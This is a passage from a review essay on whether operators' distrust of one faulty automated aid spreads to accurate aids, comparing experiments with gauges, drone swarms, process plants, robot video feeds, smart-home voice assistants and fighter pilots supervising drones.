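Ratings were lower at 50% degradation than at 5%, but they did not fall steadily, and none of the three measures changed significantly with degradation. The COVID-19 pandemic had cut recruitment short, so the study was too small to determine whether degradation had an effect. Hamdan and colleagues calculated that, even on favourable assumptions, they could reliably detect only effects that explained at least 5% of the variation, and the effects they observed explained 3% to 4%. Waiting times also varied enormously between participants and barely correlated with either set of ratings.

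Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) returned to the question in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, an online experiment that first appeared in 2022. Each participant again saw swarms with different levels of degradation, but this time the analysis controlled for the number of targets the swarm found. A swarm with many faulty robots will usually find fewer targets, so people might trust it less only because it performs worse. Even after this adjustment, participants were less willing to rely on more degraded swarms.

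Participants also thought that more degraded swarms held together and avoided obstacles less well, found fewer targets and explored the terrain less efficiently. Capiola and colleagues take the judgements about targets and exploration, and the lower willingness to rely on the swarm, as support for system-wide trust.

The support is indirect, because participants rated whole swarms and not the healthy robots in them. Suppose someone trusts every healthy robot fully and every faulty one not at all, and rates the swarm by averaging over its members. When half the robots fail, the rating drops from 100 to 50, although trust in the healthy robots has not changed. If distrust spread and trust in each healthy robot fell to 80, the rating would be 40. Researchers cannot tell from a single rating of the swarm whether distrust spread.

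Controlling for targets found removes part of this ambiguity. If people still prefer the less damaged of two swarms that found the same number of targets, they are reacting to more than the results. But that preference may be sensible, because the ratings concerned future use and a swarm that has lost half its robots has fewer left for the next mission. The faulty robots may also disrupt healthy ones, since each robot responds to its neighbours. If so, a healthy robot is less dependable in a damaged swarm than in an intact one, whereas an accurate drone's labels stay right whatever drone 1 does.

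People may not form opinions about individual robots at all. *Detecting Swarm Degradation* (2023), which repeated an earlier experiment, confirmed that people are poor at noticing when robots break away from a swarm and at estimating how many have left. *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms* found that people tend to base their decisions on a swarm's physical characteristics because they cannot clearly see how well it is doing its task. A low rating might therefore reflect a ragged formation rather than distrust that has spread from faulty robots to healthy ones.

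A cleaner experiment would measure trust in the working robots alone. After half of a 256-robot swarm had failed, participants could rate how willing they were to send the remaining 128 on a new mission. Other participants would answer the same question about an equally capable swarm of 128 that had never lost a robot. Lower trust in the first swarm would be evidence that distrust had spread from the failed robots to the working ones.

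## The case that operators judge each aid separately

The opposing view is that people can judge each aid separately if they have enough practice and the task is realistic. Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, who led the 2024 study of fighter pilots, attributes the pull-down effect to a heuristic, a mental shortcut that spares people from weighing each aid's record. Lyons told Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, that researchers had looked for the effect only in laboratories, so it was unclear whether it would appear among real operators doing realistic work. On this view, contagion may be due in large part to the students and simple simulations that most experiments use.

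The evidence for this view is partly older than the gauge experiments. It begins with simulated factories, where operators practised for many sessions.

### Trust in the parts of a simulated plant

Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant had three subsystems, two pumps and a heater (*Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 2021). An operator who distrusted one automatic controller could run that subsystem by hand and leave the others on automatic control.

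John Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) reported four experiments with the plant. In the first, faults continued to affect trust over several trials. In the second, operators' trust in the automation, confidence in their own manual control and individual leanings together explained 61% to 87% of the variation in their use of the three automatic controllers. The third, with different faults, confirmed that a model based on these three factors described operators' choices. In the fourth, operators looked more often at automation they distrusted. Foroughi and colleagues later found no such difference in attention among their three displays, which differed in reliability.

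The most direct evidence that operators trust each subsystem separately comes from Lee and Moray (1994). *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008) credits them with showing this through tests of discriminant validity, which check whether ratings of supposedly different things differ. If operators had held a single level of trust for the whole plant, their ratings of the pumps and the heater would have risen and fallen together.

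Ratings can pass such a test and still influence one another, so separate trust in this sense does not rule out some contagion. The operators' choices between automatic and manual control don't rule it out either. Lee and Moray found that people tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and to take over when they trust themselves more. Suppose an operator has a self-confidence of 60 out of 100 and trusts every controller at 80. One pump then develops a fault, and trust falls to 40 for that pump and to 70 for the heater. The operator takes over the pump and leaves the heater on automatic, as if trust in the heater hadn't changed. But it fell by 10 points while trust in the pump fell by 40, which gives a spread ratio of 0.25.

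Muir and Moray (1996) tested the spread of distrust more directly in two experiments. Jieun Lee rebuilt their plant for a replication and describes it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). A pump sent raw milk from a vat to a heater. An automatic valve then sent milk between 70°C and 85°C to the output vat, returned cooler milk to be reheated, and sent burnt milk to waste. The operator could run the pump by hand or leave it on automatic.

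Muir and Moray introduced faults into two functions of the pump. A control fault made the pump deliver a different flow from the one requested, while a display fault made the screen show the wrong flow. Each fault could be constant or vary at random.

The participants were graduate students, some with experience of process control or thermodynamics and others from engineering. They practised for at least seven sessions and until their average score reached 80%, so they knew this plant well, although they were not professional operators.

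Distrust in one function of a component reduced trust in its other function but did not spread to an independent automatic component in the same plant or to other systems. The independent component was evidently the valve, for which the original study found no significant effect, according to Jieun Lee. Yet any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered operators' trust in it, even when the plant's overall performance did not suffer.

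This is good evidence that distrust can stay confined to one component, but it comes from few people. Jieun Lee describes the replication's 12 participants as more than the original study had, so Muir and Moray could easily have missed a modest loss of trust in the valve. The valve also did a different job from the pump, so an operator who saw no connection between them might still see one between two identical drones.

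Some of the apparent spread of distrust within the pump could be uncertainty about where the fault lies. Suppose the operator requests 20 litres per second and the screen shows 22. Either the pump is delivering too much or the display is reading too high, and the operator can't tell which from the screen alone. Until the operator finds out, it makes sense to doubt both functions.

### What the failed replication tested

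FORRT, a project that promotes reproducible research, keeps an atlas of replications. Its entry for the 1996 paper, *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, lists one replication, which Jieun Lee and others published in 2021, and gives the outcome as "failed". That result concerns how trust develops over time, not whether distrust spreads from one component to another.

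Muir and Moray asked which of three beliefs best predicted an operator's overall trust at different stages. Predictability is the belief that the machine behaves consistently, dependability that the operator can count on it, and faith that it will cope with future situations. In the original experiment, faith was the best predictor at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. In the replication, dependability was the best predictor throughout.

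The first study in Jieun Lee's thesis appears to be the same experiment. Its 12 male students trained for at least eight sessions, with an average of 9.7. Three later let the plant crash, which left nine for the analysis. The students rated their trust in the pump but not in the valve, because Muir and Moray had found no significant effect there. The replication therefore could not test whether distrust spreads to an independent component.

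The students rated the pump's control and display separately, but neither kind of fault significantly affected those ratings. They may have had trouble seeing the faults. Nine of the 12 noticed that something was wrong but could not tell control errors from display errors. The replication also ran the pump at a default of 20 litres per second, whereas an illustration of the original plant showed 80, so a 10% error would be 2 litres per second instead of 8.

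In another study in the thesis, distrust did spread from the pump's display to its control. The study had 12 engineering students, 10 of whom were included in the analysis. When the display was accurate, average trust was 74.8 out of 100 in the display and 80.8 in the control. When the display made random errors, the averages fell to 59.6 and 69.0. If the two functions count as separate aids, the spread ratio (the drop in trust in the control divided by the drop in trust in the display) is about 0.78.

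Students also seemed to blame the display for the pump's mistakes. A constant control error lowered trust in the display by about 7 points, although it had no significant effect on trust in the control itself. The drop in display trust is less certain, because Jieun Lee's Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, slightly favoured no effect.

### Good and bad aids side by side

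Some of the evidence on separate trust comes from comparisons between machines and people. In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) studied how operators of a simulated plant shared work with automation and with human partners. Trust affected how operators shared work in both cases, but less strongly with a human. In the second experiment, how trustworthy operators thought they seemed to a human partner also affected how they shared work. The experiments compared types of partner, so they don't show whether people can tell a good aid from a bad one. They do suggest caution in applying results about human partners to machines, which matters for Ross's dissertation.

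Ross varied both the type of partner and its reliability. In the last of four experiments, 330 people with an average age of 21 watched two video feeds from robots searching an office building. They had to spot terrorists, unconscious civilians and bombs. Each feed had its own aid, whose recommendations participants could accept or ignore. A control group received no recommendations.

Each aid was right either 75% or 95% of the time. Ross chose these levels because people working alone in an earlier experiment were right about 82% of the time, so one aid was worse than an unaided person and the other was better. Over 60 trials, the less reliable aid made 15 errors and the more reliable one made 3. Participants worked with two less reliable aids, two more reliable ones or one of each, and nobody told them how reliable the aids were.

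Ross also varied what participants believed the aids were. Some thought they were working with two students who had done the task before, though the students' pictures were composites of many faces. Others thought they were working with two robots, either of the same type or different in colour and form. In every case, the recommendations came from the computer.

Participants who had one good aid and one bad aid could tell them apart. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated their trust in the good aid at 6.84 and in the bad one at 6.02. They agreed with the good aid 83% of the time and with the bad one 77% of the time. The task lasted about ten minutes, so people can notice a difference of this size without years of experience.

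The table compares trust in a good aid paired with another good aid to trust in each aid of a mixed pair. The last column applies the spread ratio to Ross's averages.

| Supposed partners | Good aid beside another good one | Good aid beside a bad one | Bad aid beside a good one | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 6.65 | 7.21 | 6.30 | −1.60 |
| Two robots of the same type | 7.21 | 6.63 | 5.63 | 0.37 |
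| Two robots of different types | 7.34 | 6.64 | 6.15 | 0.59 |
| All participants | 7.07 | 6.84 | 6.03 | 0.22 |

Across all participants, trust in the good aid fell about a fifth as much as trust in the bad one, and the drop was not statistically significant. Agreement with the good aid did fall significantly, from 85% to 83%. Ross concluded that people adjust to each aid's reliability, but that each aid still biases how people judge the other's advice. The bias also worked in the bad aid's favor, since people trusted it more when its partner was good (a rating of 6.03) than when both were bad (5.59).

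The results for supposed human partners raise the possibility that an accurate aid can look better beside a bad one. Trust in the good partner rose from 6.65 to 7.21 when the other partner was bad. Ross treats this as a real contrast effect, but the p-value was 0.16, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six if there were no effect. Participants did not act on the higher rating either. They agreed with the good partner 82% of the time in a mixed pair, compared with 83% and 85% for the two partners when both were good. The ratio of −1.60 is also unreliable, because it is calculated by dividing by the change in trust in the bad partner, which fell by only 0.35 points.

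With robots, the good aid lost trust instead of gaining it. The loss was significant only for robots of different types, although Ross had predicted that distrust would spread most between robots of the same type, since participants had more reason to think they worked alike. Participants with two different robots did not rate the good one significantly higher than the bad one. Each combination of partners and reliability had only about 33 participants, so the gap between ratios of 0.37 and 0.59 could be chance. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that making machines look different keeps trust in them separate.

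Ross's results fit a moderate version of the component-specific view. They contradict the claim that people with several aids form a single level of trust, but they also count against the claim that people judge each aid entirely separately, at least when the aids are robots. Because the participants were mostly young adults in a simple simulation, the results also weaken the argument that such participants are bound to treat all their aids alike.

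### Fighter pilots with four drones

The strongest evidence that experienced operators judge each aid separately comes from *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* (Lyons, Mator and colleagues, 2024). Its participants were 13 active and retired US fighter pilots with many hours in aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35. They worked in an immersive cockpit simulator, which was much closer to their real job than a panel of gauges would be.

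Dolan describes a task in which each pilot supervised four simulated Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that fly alongside a crewed fighter. The pilot watched them for errors, reported any unusual behaviour and chose one to strike a ground target. Having to choose gave the pilots a practical reason to work out which drones they could depend on.

Each pilot flew six trials and rated all four drones after each one, giving 24 drone observations per pilot. In four of the trials, one drone made an error, and the other two trials were error-free. Faulty drones accounted for 4 of the 24 observations, or 17%. Another 12 were of reliable drones flying beside a faulty one, and the remaining 8 were of drones in error-free trials. If distrust had spread, the pilots should have rated the 12 reliable drones lower than the 8 in error-free trials.

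The pilots came to trust the drone that erred less, but their trust in the reliable drones beside it did not fall significantly. They also found the faulty drone more demanding to supervise than the reliable ones, and they reported less workload for drones they trusted more. Lyons and colleagues concluded that the pilots had used a component-specific strategy.

The researchers also tested whether pilots would distinguish more sharply between drones that seemed to be of different kinds. In some trials, they gave the drones different types of names and supposedly different capabilities, but this made no significant difference to the pilots' trust. Lyons was surprised, but suggested that the scenario may have given the pilots too little reason to care about the drones' capabilities. Different names would also have had little effect if the pilots were already judging each drone separately.

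The result seriously challenges the idea that contagion is universal. The participants were pilots who do this kind of work, and they rated each drone soon after seeing it, so they didn't have to recall a whole session. The result is weaker evidence that contagion was absent, because a sample of 13 could miss a small loss of trust and the instruction to look for errors may have helped the pilots single out the faulty drone. Distrust could also have lingered from one trial to the next, which would have lowered ratings in the error-free trials too and made any spread harder to see.

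The study also does not establish that experience kept the pilots' trust separate, because all the participants were experienced and no novices did the same task for comparison. The realistic setting, the need to choose a drone for the strike, and the small number of errors could each have contributed. Lyons noted the small sample, called the work just one study, and said that other researchers should repeat it with different people and in different fields.

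Later research on trust in fighter cockpits includes *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust when Controlling Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), which examines how trust depends on the accuracy of the recommendations that pilots receive while controlling such drones. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) explores ways to match a pilot's attention and trust to an autopilot that flies the pilot's own aircraft. A direct replication of Lyons's result would need pilots to supervise several drones of unequal reliability and rate each one separately.

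## Why the experiments disagree

The studies that found a pull-down effect differ in several ways at once from those that did not. Participants had different amounts of practice and other work to do, and different chances of finding out which aid was at fault. Researchers also measured trust in different ways, and some tested too few people to detect a modest effect.

### Could participants tell which aid had erred?

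Equal trust in every aid can mean that the operator doesn't know which one is faulty. Suppose an operator knows that one of four drones is right 70% of the time and that the others are always right, but can't tell which is which. The best estimate for each drone is then 92.5%, the average of the four. Trust in each drone falls by 7.5 points and the spread ratio is 1, even though the operator would treat the drones separately if they knew which one was faulty.

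An operator who is unsure which drone is faulty should lose some trust in all of them. Suppose a faulty drone deserves 70% trust and a sound one 100%. An operator who is 60% sure that drone 1 is the faulty one, and divides the other 40% equally among the remaining three, should trust drone 1 at 82% (100 − 0.6 × 30) and each of the others at 96% (100 − 0.133 × 30). The spread ratio is the drop in trust for each of the others divided by the drop for drone 1, which is 4 ÷ 18, or about 0.22. A modest pull-down can therefore come from uncertainty about which drone is faulty, even if the operator has no general tendency to treat the aids as one system.

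The uninformed participants in Shaw's four-drone experiment, who rated all the drones about the same, may have been in a similar position. The fighter pilots, however, were prompted by the experimenters about any errors they missed. Comparing these students with the pilots therefore partly means comparing people who didn't know where the fault was with people who did.

Ignorance can't explain all the results, however. Distrust still spread among the informed participants in Walliser and colleagues' four-drone experiment and Geels and colleagues' four-gauge task. In Winter and colleagues' passenger survey, the scenario said that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake, so respondents didn't have to work out which device had failed. They still lost trust in the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and video screen.

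Knowing which aid is faulty seems to affect how sharply people distinguish between aids more than whether the accurate ones lose any trust. Experimenters could easily check this by asking participants at the end which aid had made the errors and separately analysing those who answered correctly. If the accurate aids lost trust only among participants who named the wrong aid or none, that loss, known as the pull-down effect, would mostly be due to participants failing to identify the faulty aid.

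### Workload and freedom to choose

Jeremy Lopez and Richard Pak proposed a different explanation in their 2020 review, *Does One Bad Machine Spoil the Bunch?* They noted that the studies supporting system-wide trust tended to give participants little decisional freedom, or flexibility in how they used an automated system. Lopez and colleagues name three features that restrict this freedom: time limits (as in the experiment with three displays), a difficult main task (as in the eight-gauge experiment), and a second task (as in a flight simulation by Bean, Rice and Keller). Under such pressure, people may feel they can keep up only by relying completely on the automation. On this account, people with little freedom may be able to form only system-wide trust, while those with a lot of freedom can form either system-wide or component-specific trust.

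The smart-home experiment gave participants a lot of freedom. They had one task, worked at their own pace, faced no penalty for mistakes and could set the lights by hand at any time. They rated their confidence in managing without the aids at more than 90 out of 100, and at first they used any given aid in only about a third of the trials. After one of the four aids began to fail, trust in the other three either rose or stayed roughly level, depending on the version of the system. Either result fits the proposal, but all participants had the same freedom, so the experiment could not test whether freedom made the difference.

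The proposed mechanism, complete reliance on every aid, would explain why people treat good and bad aids alike, but not why their trust in the good ones falls. Informed participants with a faulty drone also checked the labels more often and looked at the photographs for longer, which is the opposite of relying completely on the automation. Limited attention is a more plausible link between workload and contagion. It may have kept participants in the two-gauge experiment from following each aid's record.

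The evidence on workload is mixed. Distrust spread in Keller and Rice's two-gauge experiment, which had a second task, but also in the four-gauge follow-up, which had none, and among survey respondents, who had no task at all. The fighter pilots were busy, yet they kept their trust in each aid separate. Participants in Foroughi and colleagues' experiment watched the three displays about equally under both low and high workload. If workload were what made people treat aids alike, they should have watched the least reliable display most when workload was low.

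In a proper test, half of the participants would work under a deadline or with a second task, and half at their own pace. Within each half, some would have a faulty aid alongside accurate ones, and others would have only accurate ones. If Lopez and Pak are right, the fault will lower trust in the accurate aids more in the busy half. If trust fell 10 points under pressure and 3 points without it, for example, the test would need to detect the 7-point difference between those losses. Detecting a difference between losses of half a standard deviation with 80% probability takes about 500 people in four equal groups, compared with about 130 to detect a difference of that size between two groups. A second version could hold the workload constant and vary only whether participants were free to switch an aid off, because a busy operator may still have that choice.

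### Practice with the aids and experience of the job

Most participants in these experiments spent less than an hour with their aids. Lopez and colleagues count only three studies that ran over several days: two by Lee and Moray on the pasteurisation plant, and the comparison of human and automated partners by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan. All three are among the few that found component-specific trust.

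Practice could matter because operators need many trials to learn that an aid is accurate. After 10 correct answers in a row, an operator with no other information can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 26%. After 50, that limit drops to about 6%. In a short session, an operator therefore has good reason to be unsure about even an aid that has made no mistakes, and a neighbouring aid's errors can easily lower trust in it. Errors also affect trust more than successes do, as *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* found when 75 people rated their trust in a memory aid after each of 40 trials.

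The order of events may matter as much as the amount of practice. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports that Lee and Moray's participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones over three days, rating their trust after each. The pump failed on trials 26 and 40, so every controller had a long record of working before the first failure. The smart-home participants likewise had 12 trials without errors before one aid became unreliable, an order that Lopez and colleagues chose because early errors damage trust more than later ones. In the four-drone experiment, drone 1 could err from the first target, so participants had already seen the automation fail when they were deciding how much to trust the accurate drones.

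The pilots flew only six trials with these drones, so they had far less practice with their aids than the students in the plant studies had with theirs. If experience kept the pilots' trust separate, it was general experience of supervising equipment and other aircraft, not the practice with one particular system that the plant studies point to.

Some results count against both versions. Ross's young participants could tell a good aid from a bad one after about ten minutes, with little loss of trust in the good one. According to Lopez and colleagues, Foroughi and colleagues recruited military cadets who may have known something about such systems. Yet the cadets watched all the displays equally. In 2022, Lopez and colleagues still described the effect of exposure as untested. Researchers could test it without experts by bringing novices back for several sessions with the same aids and seeing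 whether the spread ratio falls.

### What the researchers measured

The experiments disagree partly because researchers classify the same result differently. If trust in a faulty aid falls by 40 points and trust in the other aids falls by 8, researchers who ask only whether people distinguish between the aids may call the result component-specific, while Lopez and colleagues would call it system-wide.

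The smart-home experiment shows how poorly the label can match the pull-down effect. Half of the participants heard one voice for all four rooms, and half heard a different voice for each room. The figures below are averages from the paper, except for the spread ratio, which is calculated from them.

With one voice, trust in the faulty aid fell from 47 to 21, while average trust in the three accurate aids rose from 46 to 65, giving a spread ratio of about −0.74. With four voices, trust in the faulty aid fell from 45 to 24, while average trust in the accurate aids fell from 45 to 42, giving a ratio of about 0.15. That three-point drop was not statistically significant. Lopez and colleagues classify the one-voice result as system-wide trust, because the fault coincided with changes in trust in every aid, and the four-voice result as component-specific. Yet trust in the accurate aids didn't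 fall in the one-voice version. Those aids may have looked better by comparison with the faulty one, or participants may have been correcting ratings that were much too low for aids that had never erred. Practice alone is less likely to explain such a correction, since participants with four voices had just as many trials and their ratings of the accurate aids didn't rise.

Ratings and behaviour also led to different conclusions. The number of voices changed the pattern of ratings but had no significant effect on how often participants used each aid. This doesn't necessarily mean that the two measures diverged. Average use of the accurate aids changed much as the ratings did, rising from 34% to 51% of trials with one voice and going from 36% to 35% with four. Use varied so widely between people, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points, that a difference of this size could have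 been chance.

The timing of the ratings may matter too. The pilots rated their aids after every trial, as did Lee and Moray's participants, whereas participants in the four-drone experiment rated theirs only at the end. Ratings made from memory at the end should look more alike across aids, even if people treated the aids differently during the task.

### Small samples and differences between people

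The best evidence that experts trust each aid separately comes from only 13 pilots. A simple test would compare each pilot's average trust rating of the reliable drones with and without a faulty one beside them. With 13 pilots and the usual 5% significance threshold, this paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in trust only if the average fall is at least about 0.85 times the standard deviation of the change across pilots. By a common rule of thumb, 0.8 standard deviations is a large effect. The test would have only a 38% chance of detecting a medium-sized fall of 0.5 standard deviations, and raising that chance to 80% would take 34 pilots.

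If, for example, the pilots' changes in trust had a standard deviation of 12 points on a 100-point scale, the study could reliably detect only falls of about 10 points or more. Compared with a 40-point fall in trust in the faulty drone, a 10-point fall would give a spread ratio of 0.25, slightly more than the 0.22 calculated from Ross's averages for all participants. So the pilots' distrust could have spread about as much as that of Ross's participants without the study detecting it.

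These figures are only a guide. Each pilot contributed 20 ratings of reliable drones, and averaging them makes a fall of a given size easier to detect because it removes some of the random variation, though not the real differences between pilots. Lyons was suitably careful when he told PsyPost that the researchers "found no evidence" of contamination. Small samples can also exaggerate an effect. Keller and Rice's conference experiment had 36 participants, and a study of that size is most likely to reach significance when chance has made the effect look bigger than it is.

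People may also differ in the direction of the effect. Chung and Yang's 2026 study, summarised in Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026), examined how each participant judged one agent in the presence of another. Some participants showed assimilation, where their trust in one agent moved towards their trust in the other. Fewer showed contrast, where the difference between the two grew, and some showed no bias. The work was exploratory, but it suggests that there may be no general answer to whether people use system-wide or component-specific trust.

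A mixture of this kind would make the results of small studies especially erratic. For example, half of all operators might lose 15 points of trust in an accurate aid when a neighbouring aid fails, while three in ten don't change and two in ten gain 10 points. The average would be a fall of 5.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 10. A paired test with 13 such people would fail to detect the fall more often than not, even though half of them had lost substantial trust. Two research teams could also reach different averages simply because one recruited more people prone to contrast.

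### The studies side by side

The table covers the main experiments and one survey on what happens to trust in the better aids when a worse one is beside them. It leaves out the studies of the three displays and the swarms because they did not measure this.

| Study | Operators | Aids | Share faulty | Knowledge of the fault | Workload | Measure | Trust in the better aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
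| Gauges: Keller and Rice, Geels and colleagues, Tunstall and colleagues | Mostly students | 2, 4 or 8 | 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 | Information and feedback varied with four gauges | Second task with two gauges, none with four | Agreement, compliance, reliance | Fell |
| Drones: Walliser and colleagues, Shaw | 161 students | 4 | 1/4 | Two of four groups had accuracy rates and feedback | One task, brief looks at photographs | Ratings, checking, accuracy | Fell, even with full information |
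| Flight survey: Winter and colleagues | 98 Europeans | 5 | 1/5 | Scenario identified the device | No task | Ratings | Fell |
| Robot video feeds: Ross | 330 people, average age 21 | 2 | 1/2 | Not told the reliabilities | Two feeds for about ten minutes | Ratings, agreement | Ratings fell slightly (not significant), agreement fell |
| Plant: Lee and Moray | Participants with three days' practice | 3 | 1/3 | Fault affected the running of the plant | Running the plant | Ratings, use of automation | No fall found |
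| Plant: Muir and Moray | Graduate students with at least seven practice sessions | 2 | 1/2 | Fault affected flow or its display | Running the plant | Ratings | No significant fall |
| Smart home: Lopez and colleagues | 82 students | 4 | 1/4 | A voice reported each failure | One task at own pace | Ratings, use | Rose with one voice, little change with four |
| Cockpit: Lyons and colleagues | 13 fighter pilots | 4 | 1/4 in four of six trials | Prompted about missed errors | Several duties | Ratings | No significant fall |

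Workload fits the results poorly, and the share of faulty aids doesn't explain them either. A quarter of the aids were faulty both in the four-drone experiment, where distrust spread, and in the smart home experiment, where it did not. Participants' knowledge of the fault fits better, because in all four studies that found no significant fall in trust, they had some direct sign of what had failed. But the informed drone supervisors and the survey respondents also knew about the fault, and they still rated the other devices lower.

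Practice or professional experience fits every row except the smart home, where the participants were students who had used the system for less than an hour. Freedom to choose fits every row if it means being able to give work to one aid and withhold it from another. The plant operators could run each subsystem by hand, the smart-home participants could do the same for each room, and the pilots chose one drone for the strike. In the gauge and four-drone experiments, each aid had already given its answer, and the operator could only accept, check or overrule it. Deciding whether to use a particular aid may prompt people to think about that aid's record.

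This reading slightly favors Lopez and Pak's proposal, with the emphasis on choice rather than time pressure. It relies heavily on one experiment with students, in which the aids also reported their own failures, and small samples could still explain the results from the pilots and from Muir and Moray's plant. None of the studies in the table varied practice, workload, freedom to choose and knowledge of the fault together, so comparing the studies can't separate the effects of these factors.

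## What makes people treat separate aids as one system

Distrust can only spread through "the system" if people have some idea of what the system includes. A driver whose adaptive cruise control brakes for no reason might lose trust in the cruise control, in all of the car's driving aids, or in the whole car. Lopez and colleagues argue that people decide what belongs to a system from what they can see. Adaptive cruise control runs on many algorithms, but drivers experience a single function and so count it as one aid. As they use the interface, they build a mental model, a set of beliefs about what parts a machine has and how they affect one another.

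Among Muir and Moray's plant operators, distrust spread between the pump's two functions but not to the valve, so they seem to have treated the pump as one system, separate from the valve. If people group aids by how they look or sound, a designer could change the grouping by changing those features.

Moving the boundary between groups of aids would change how many aids lose the operator's trust and how much each one loses. Suppose four gauges each have an aid, one aid is right 70% of the time, the other three are always right, and the operator trusts each aid according to its group's average accuracy. If all four gauges form one group, trust in every aid is 92.5%. If they form two pairs, trust is 85% in the faulty aid and the accurate aid paired with it, and 100% in the other two. Pairing lowers trust in one accurate aid by a further 7.5 points, but it reduces the average loss across the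 three accurate aids from 7.5 points to 5 and the spread ratio from 1 to 0.33.

### Grouping and appearance

Gestalt psychology studies how people perceive separate items as wholes. People tend to see items as belonging together when they are close to each other, look alike or move together. Bean, Rice and Keller (2011), in *The effect of Gestalt psychology on the system-wide trust strategy in automation*, applied this idea to a simulated flight with aids of varying reliability. According to Lopez and colleagues, participants adopted system-wide trust and, as a result, performed worse with every aid, including the reliable ones.

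Poor performance with every aid shows the harm system-wide trust can do, but not which aids people treated as one system. An experimenter could find out by comparing trust in an accurate gauge inside the faulty gauge's visual group with trust in an accurate gauge outside it. In the example of the two pairs, the gauge inside the group would lose 15 points of trust and the one outside would lose none.

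Kluck, Kohn and colleagues (2018), in *Stereotypical of Us to Stereotype Them*, tried to separate drones by their appearance. Each participant identified targets with the help of four drones, which looked alike for half of the participants and differed in colour, wing shape and size for the other half. Shaw, a co-author, had proposed a similar comparison of identical and different drones. The researchers drew on Gestalt principles and on the psychologist Donald Campbell's work about what makes a collection of people seem like a single entity.

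Lopez and colleagues report that trust ratings and compliance both followed a system-wide pattern, whichever set of drones participants had. They suspect that participants noticed the differences but still thought of each aircraft as just another drone. This is plausible, since colour and wing shape do not obviously affect how well a drone identifies a target.

Distrust could have spread further in one group than in the other even though both showed a system-wide pattern. For example, spread ratios of 0.5 with identical drones and 0.2 with different ones would both count as system-wide trust, but the differences in paint and wings would have prevented more than half of the spread.

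Two other experiments also found no sign that giving machines different appearances or labels limits the spread of distrust. Ross's participants lost at least as much trust in the good robot when the bad one had a different colour and form as when the two looked alike. Different names and supposed capabilities did not significantly change the fighter pilots' trust. Both tests were weak, because Ross's groups were small and the pilots' distrust spread too little for the labels to reduce it much. Still, repainting or renaming drones to contain distrust has no experimental support so far.

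### One voice or four

A voice might separate aids better than paint does, because people associate a voice with an individual. Nass, Steuer and Tauber found in 1994 that people treat different voices as different actors even when the voices come from the same computer. Lopez and colleagues based their smart-home experiment on this finding. They treat voice as a form of "humanness design", their term for features that help a machine connect and communicate with its user.

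Half of the students saw one assistant in charge of all four rooms. The others saw four assistants, each with its own room, name and synthetic female voice. After each trial, an assistant said in the first person whether it had adjusted the lights correctly, but only for rooms the student had asked it to handle. The living room's aid became faulty in the second block.

Trust in the accurate aids barely fell when the aids had four voices (a spread ratio of 0.15) and rose when they shared one (−0.74). The one-voice result is a contrast effect, the opposite of spreading distrust, although Lopez and colleagues call it system-wide trust. Because distrust did not spread even with a single voice, the experiment can't show that separate voices stop it from spreading.

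Using one voice for all the aids did not make students treat them alike. By the end, students who heard one voice rated the accurate aids 44 points above the faulty one on average, while those who heard four voices rated them only 18 points above it. If a shared voice had made students see the aids as one system, the gap should have been smaller among those who heard one voice.

Perhaps a single assistant made it easier for students to compare rooms, because the same voice reported its failures in the living room and its successes elsewhere. Reporting its failures may also have made the assistant seem honest, and so made students more likely to believe its reports of success. With four voices, only the living room's assistant reported any failures. The experiment did not test either explanation.

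The two groups may also have learned different amounts about the aids, because students heard from an aid only when they used it. In the 48 trials of the second block, students with one voice used each accurate aid about 24 times on average, compared with about 17 times for students with four voices. Lopez and colleagues rule out exposure as an explanation for the ratings because this difference was not significant. But the difference may still be real, and seeing an aid perform faultlessly 24 times is a better reason to trust it than seeing it do so 17 times. Trust could also have caused the difference, if students made more use of aids they had already come to trust.

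Lopez and colleagues suggest that human-like design might explain why trust in the accurate aids rose in their experiment but fell in the gauge and drone experiments. They cite Ross, whose results differed between supposed human partners and robots. Human-like design could explain a difference between talking assistants and silent gauges, but not the difference between one voice and four, because both groups heard human-sounding speech. Adding a group with silent aids would show how much the voices mattered. Adding a group whose four aids all stayed perfect would show whether trust in the accurate aids would have risen without a fault.

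### Failures on imagined flights and drives

Surveys about imagined journeys suggest that people can treat a whole vehicle as one system. The false oxygen-mask alarm lowered passengers' trust in the aircraft's other devices. The false fuel warning also lowered drivers' trust in the other devices they rated, which were the cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes. Winter, Rice and Reid conclude in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust in Aircraft* that people see an aircraft's devices as parts of one system even when the devices are logically independent.

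The effect also appears in a much larger sample. For *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Make Predictions About Trust in Transportation Automation* (2016), Winter, Rice and colleagues gave aircraft and rental-car scenarios to 782 people in the United States and India. They found system-wide trust with both vehicles and in both countries, though there were some cultural differences.

Oxygen masks and landing gear look different and do different jobs, so distrust can evidently spread between devices that have little in common except the aircraft. In Muir and Moray's study, the pump and valve also did different jobs, but distrust may have stayed with the pump because the plant operators had watched the valve work through many practice sessions. The passengers knew nothing about the landing gear's record.

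Similarity and related functions could still affect how far distrust spreads. In the two American surveys by Rice and colleagues, trust fell by quite different amounts for different devices. But their statistical test includes the device that failed, which should lose the most trust in any case, so it doesn't establish that the other devices differed among themselves. For example, it doesn't show that the autopilot lost more trust than the video screens.

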